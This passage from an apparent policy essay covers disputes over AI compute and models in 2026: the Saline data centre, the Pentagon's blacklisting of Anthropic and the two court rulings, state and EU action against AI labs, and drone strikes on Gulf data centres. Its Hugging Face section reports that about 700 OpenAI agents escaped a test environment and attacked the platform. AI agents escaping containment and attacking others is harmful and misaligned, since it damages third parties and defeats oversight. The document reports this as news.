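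By April the developer had its financing and major construction was under way. The campus is expected to draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of the current peak load of DTE, the local utility. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, was still contesting the power contracts, which DTE had released with heavy redactions (Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026)).

Oracle and OpenAI therefore prevailed, and the result has held so far. The developer had a state law on its side and could afford a long lawsuit. No owner could have threatened to switch off hardware, because there was none in Saline when the board gave in. As the example of the 100,000-accelerator cluster suggested, a local government is strongest before construction starts, but this helps little if state law favours the builder.

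Authorities with firmer legal powers have done better. Marciniak describes how Ireland's energy regulator wrote a new policy for connecting data centres to the grid, and how Ohio introduced an electricity tariff meant to make large data centres pay more of the cost of serving them. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of Google's planned data centre at Cerrillos, in Santiago, to cover the effects of climate change. Google later said it would restart the permit process with a design that used less water. Developers can still leave a jurisdiction whose requirements are too strict, and Marciniak notes that the biggest buyers of electricity may be large enough to influence a region's power planning while remaining free to choose another region.

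### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious recent dispute was over the use of AI models. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to lift the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

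Anthropic could refuse to sign, but it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. A developer has little control over a model it has handed over to run on someone else's machines. Anthropic could still control how it trained the next model and whether it sold it.

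The government had more options. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. He also told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors to choose from.

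Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic's refusal did less harm to the Pentagon because a competitor was ready to take its place.

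The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or other manipulation |
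| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's evidence that Anthropic was a danger was a four-page memorandum dated after the two announcements of 27 February. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also pointed out that threatening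 to use the Defense Production Act made sense only if Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur.

Anthropic cited the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, but Lin ruled that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the power to tell agencies what to buy. Her ruling protected Anthropic from a punishment that reached far beyond its Pentagon contract, but left the government free to end that contract.

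The appeals court in Washington read its broader statute differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic, whatever its motives, had "manipulated" the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the disputed contract term, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting hostile and deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that openly enforced terms it disliked.

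The majority's reasoning matters to compute owners as well as developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that it could apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment, because that company could "deny" the government access. Every cloud provider can do this. In the physical version of the thesis, an owner's power comes from its ability to switch off a tenant. The government could use that ability as a legal reason to exclude the owner.

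On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

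So far each side has kept what it could keep without the other's cooperation. The Pentagon has removed Anthropic from its supply chain, but the designation did not get it unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares when it listed on 19 November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The wider ban on Anthropic dealing with defence contractors would have been more dangerous for the company, but the government obeyed a preliminary injunction against it for more than five months before Lin's final ruling. The government also had reasons to keep talking to Anthropic. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, White House officials met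 the company to discuss working together on its newest model, Mythos.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would let it compel a company to supply an AI model on terms the company rejects. A government that won such a case would still depend on the company's engineers to train the next model.

### After the Hugging Face attack

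California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after about 700 of its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. He sued under the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its tests and misled the public about their safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

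OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). When the case began, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had yet decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

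Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, which are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company that spent billions on compute last year. California courts have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading statement, however, and a million such people would make the figure $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations. The greatest threat to its independence is probably the court order he is seeking, because a judge could then supervise how the company tests its models.

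Other authorities are also pursuing OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)), and a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation of the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states had already sued, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and other users. The states are targeting the developer that ran the agents, although other companies own most of the hardware OpenAI uses.

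The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It needed no new law on AI because it is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC cannot itself punish a company for ignoring such a demand. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that still refuses is then in contempt of court. Railway regulators before 1906 also had to go to a judge first, but an order to produce documents is much easier to get than an order to cut prices.

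The European Commission has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell the developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The company has to go to the EU's courts to challenge a decision.

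These powers apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the chips are. They give Europe, which has few large clusters of its own, a say over models trained in Texas. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this puts incidents like the Hugging Face attack outside the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within weeks, which could test that argument.

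### Drones in the Gulf

The parties to all these disputes accepted that courts or contracts would settle them. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon told cloud customers that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their workloads to other regions.

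Amazon's undisputed ownership did not protect its data centres from drones. The company had guards, locks and backup power, but a data centre relies on the air defence of the country it stands in to stop drones. Commonly cited estimates put the cost of Iran's mass-produced attack drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each, while the Abilene campus has cost about $31 billion and could not be moved if a war started.

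An owner can limit the damage by spreading its machines over many sites, as Amazon does. This is harder with the largest AI clusters, such as the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses, because their accelerators have to work together.

The attackers could break the machines but not use them, so this kind of force is quite a good way to deny compute to others but a poor way to acquire it. An owner that hoped to defy its own government would be in a worse position than Amazon, because that government would control the surrounding air defences as well as the power line.

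### Money and elections

Companies can also avoid a dispute by influencing the law before it applies to them. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders worry that arguments over data centres distract people from AI companies' wider political and financial influence.

Part of this influence is public because American law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which owns its clusters but also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million.

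The sums in election campaigns are larger. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, especially separate rules in each state. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more regulation.

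Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups favouring safety rules had done well. This is some evidence that AI investors and executives cannot simply buy legislators, but weaker evidence that AI companies lack influence, because Anthropic had funded the side that did better. A strict new law would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

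### The disputes nobody sees

A count of who won past disputes would depend mostly on which conflicts became public. A company that expects to lose has good reason to comply quietly, and regulators have good reason not to write rules they expect to lose a fight over. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) makes a related argument about lawsuits. Clear cases tend to settle, so the ones that reach trial are mainly those that either side might win, and trial results are a poor guide to the cases that settled.

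Suppose that companies and governments want different things on 100 occasions. On 70 of them, officials expect to lose and propose nothing. On 20, the company expects to lose and complies. The other 10 become public disputes, of which each side wins five. Companies get their way 75 times. If the 70 and the 20 were swapped, companies would get their way only 25 times. In both cases, the public would see ten disputes, with five won by each side.

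Disputes resolved with little publicity can favour either side. American officials prevailed in the dispute over Oracle's lease to Tencent, although no rule clearly applied. In Saline, the board settled in a closed meeting, and outsiders could read only redacted versions of the power contracts. Microsoft's Israeli contract became a public issue because people leaked information to journalists, and similar contracts without a leak may have continued.

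California's SB 1047 suggests how a rule for compute owners can fail before they have to decide whether to obey it. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, was mainly about the safety of very expensive AI models. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train such a model, and to be able to shut those customers down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Newsom may well have meant what he said, and nobody can tell how much the companies' opposition influenced him. In 2025 the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, without the duties for cluster operators.
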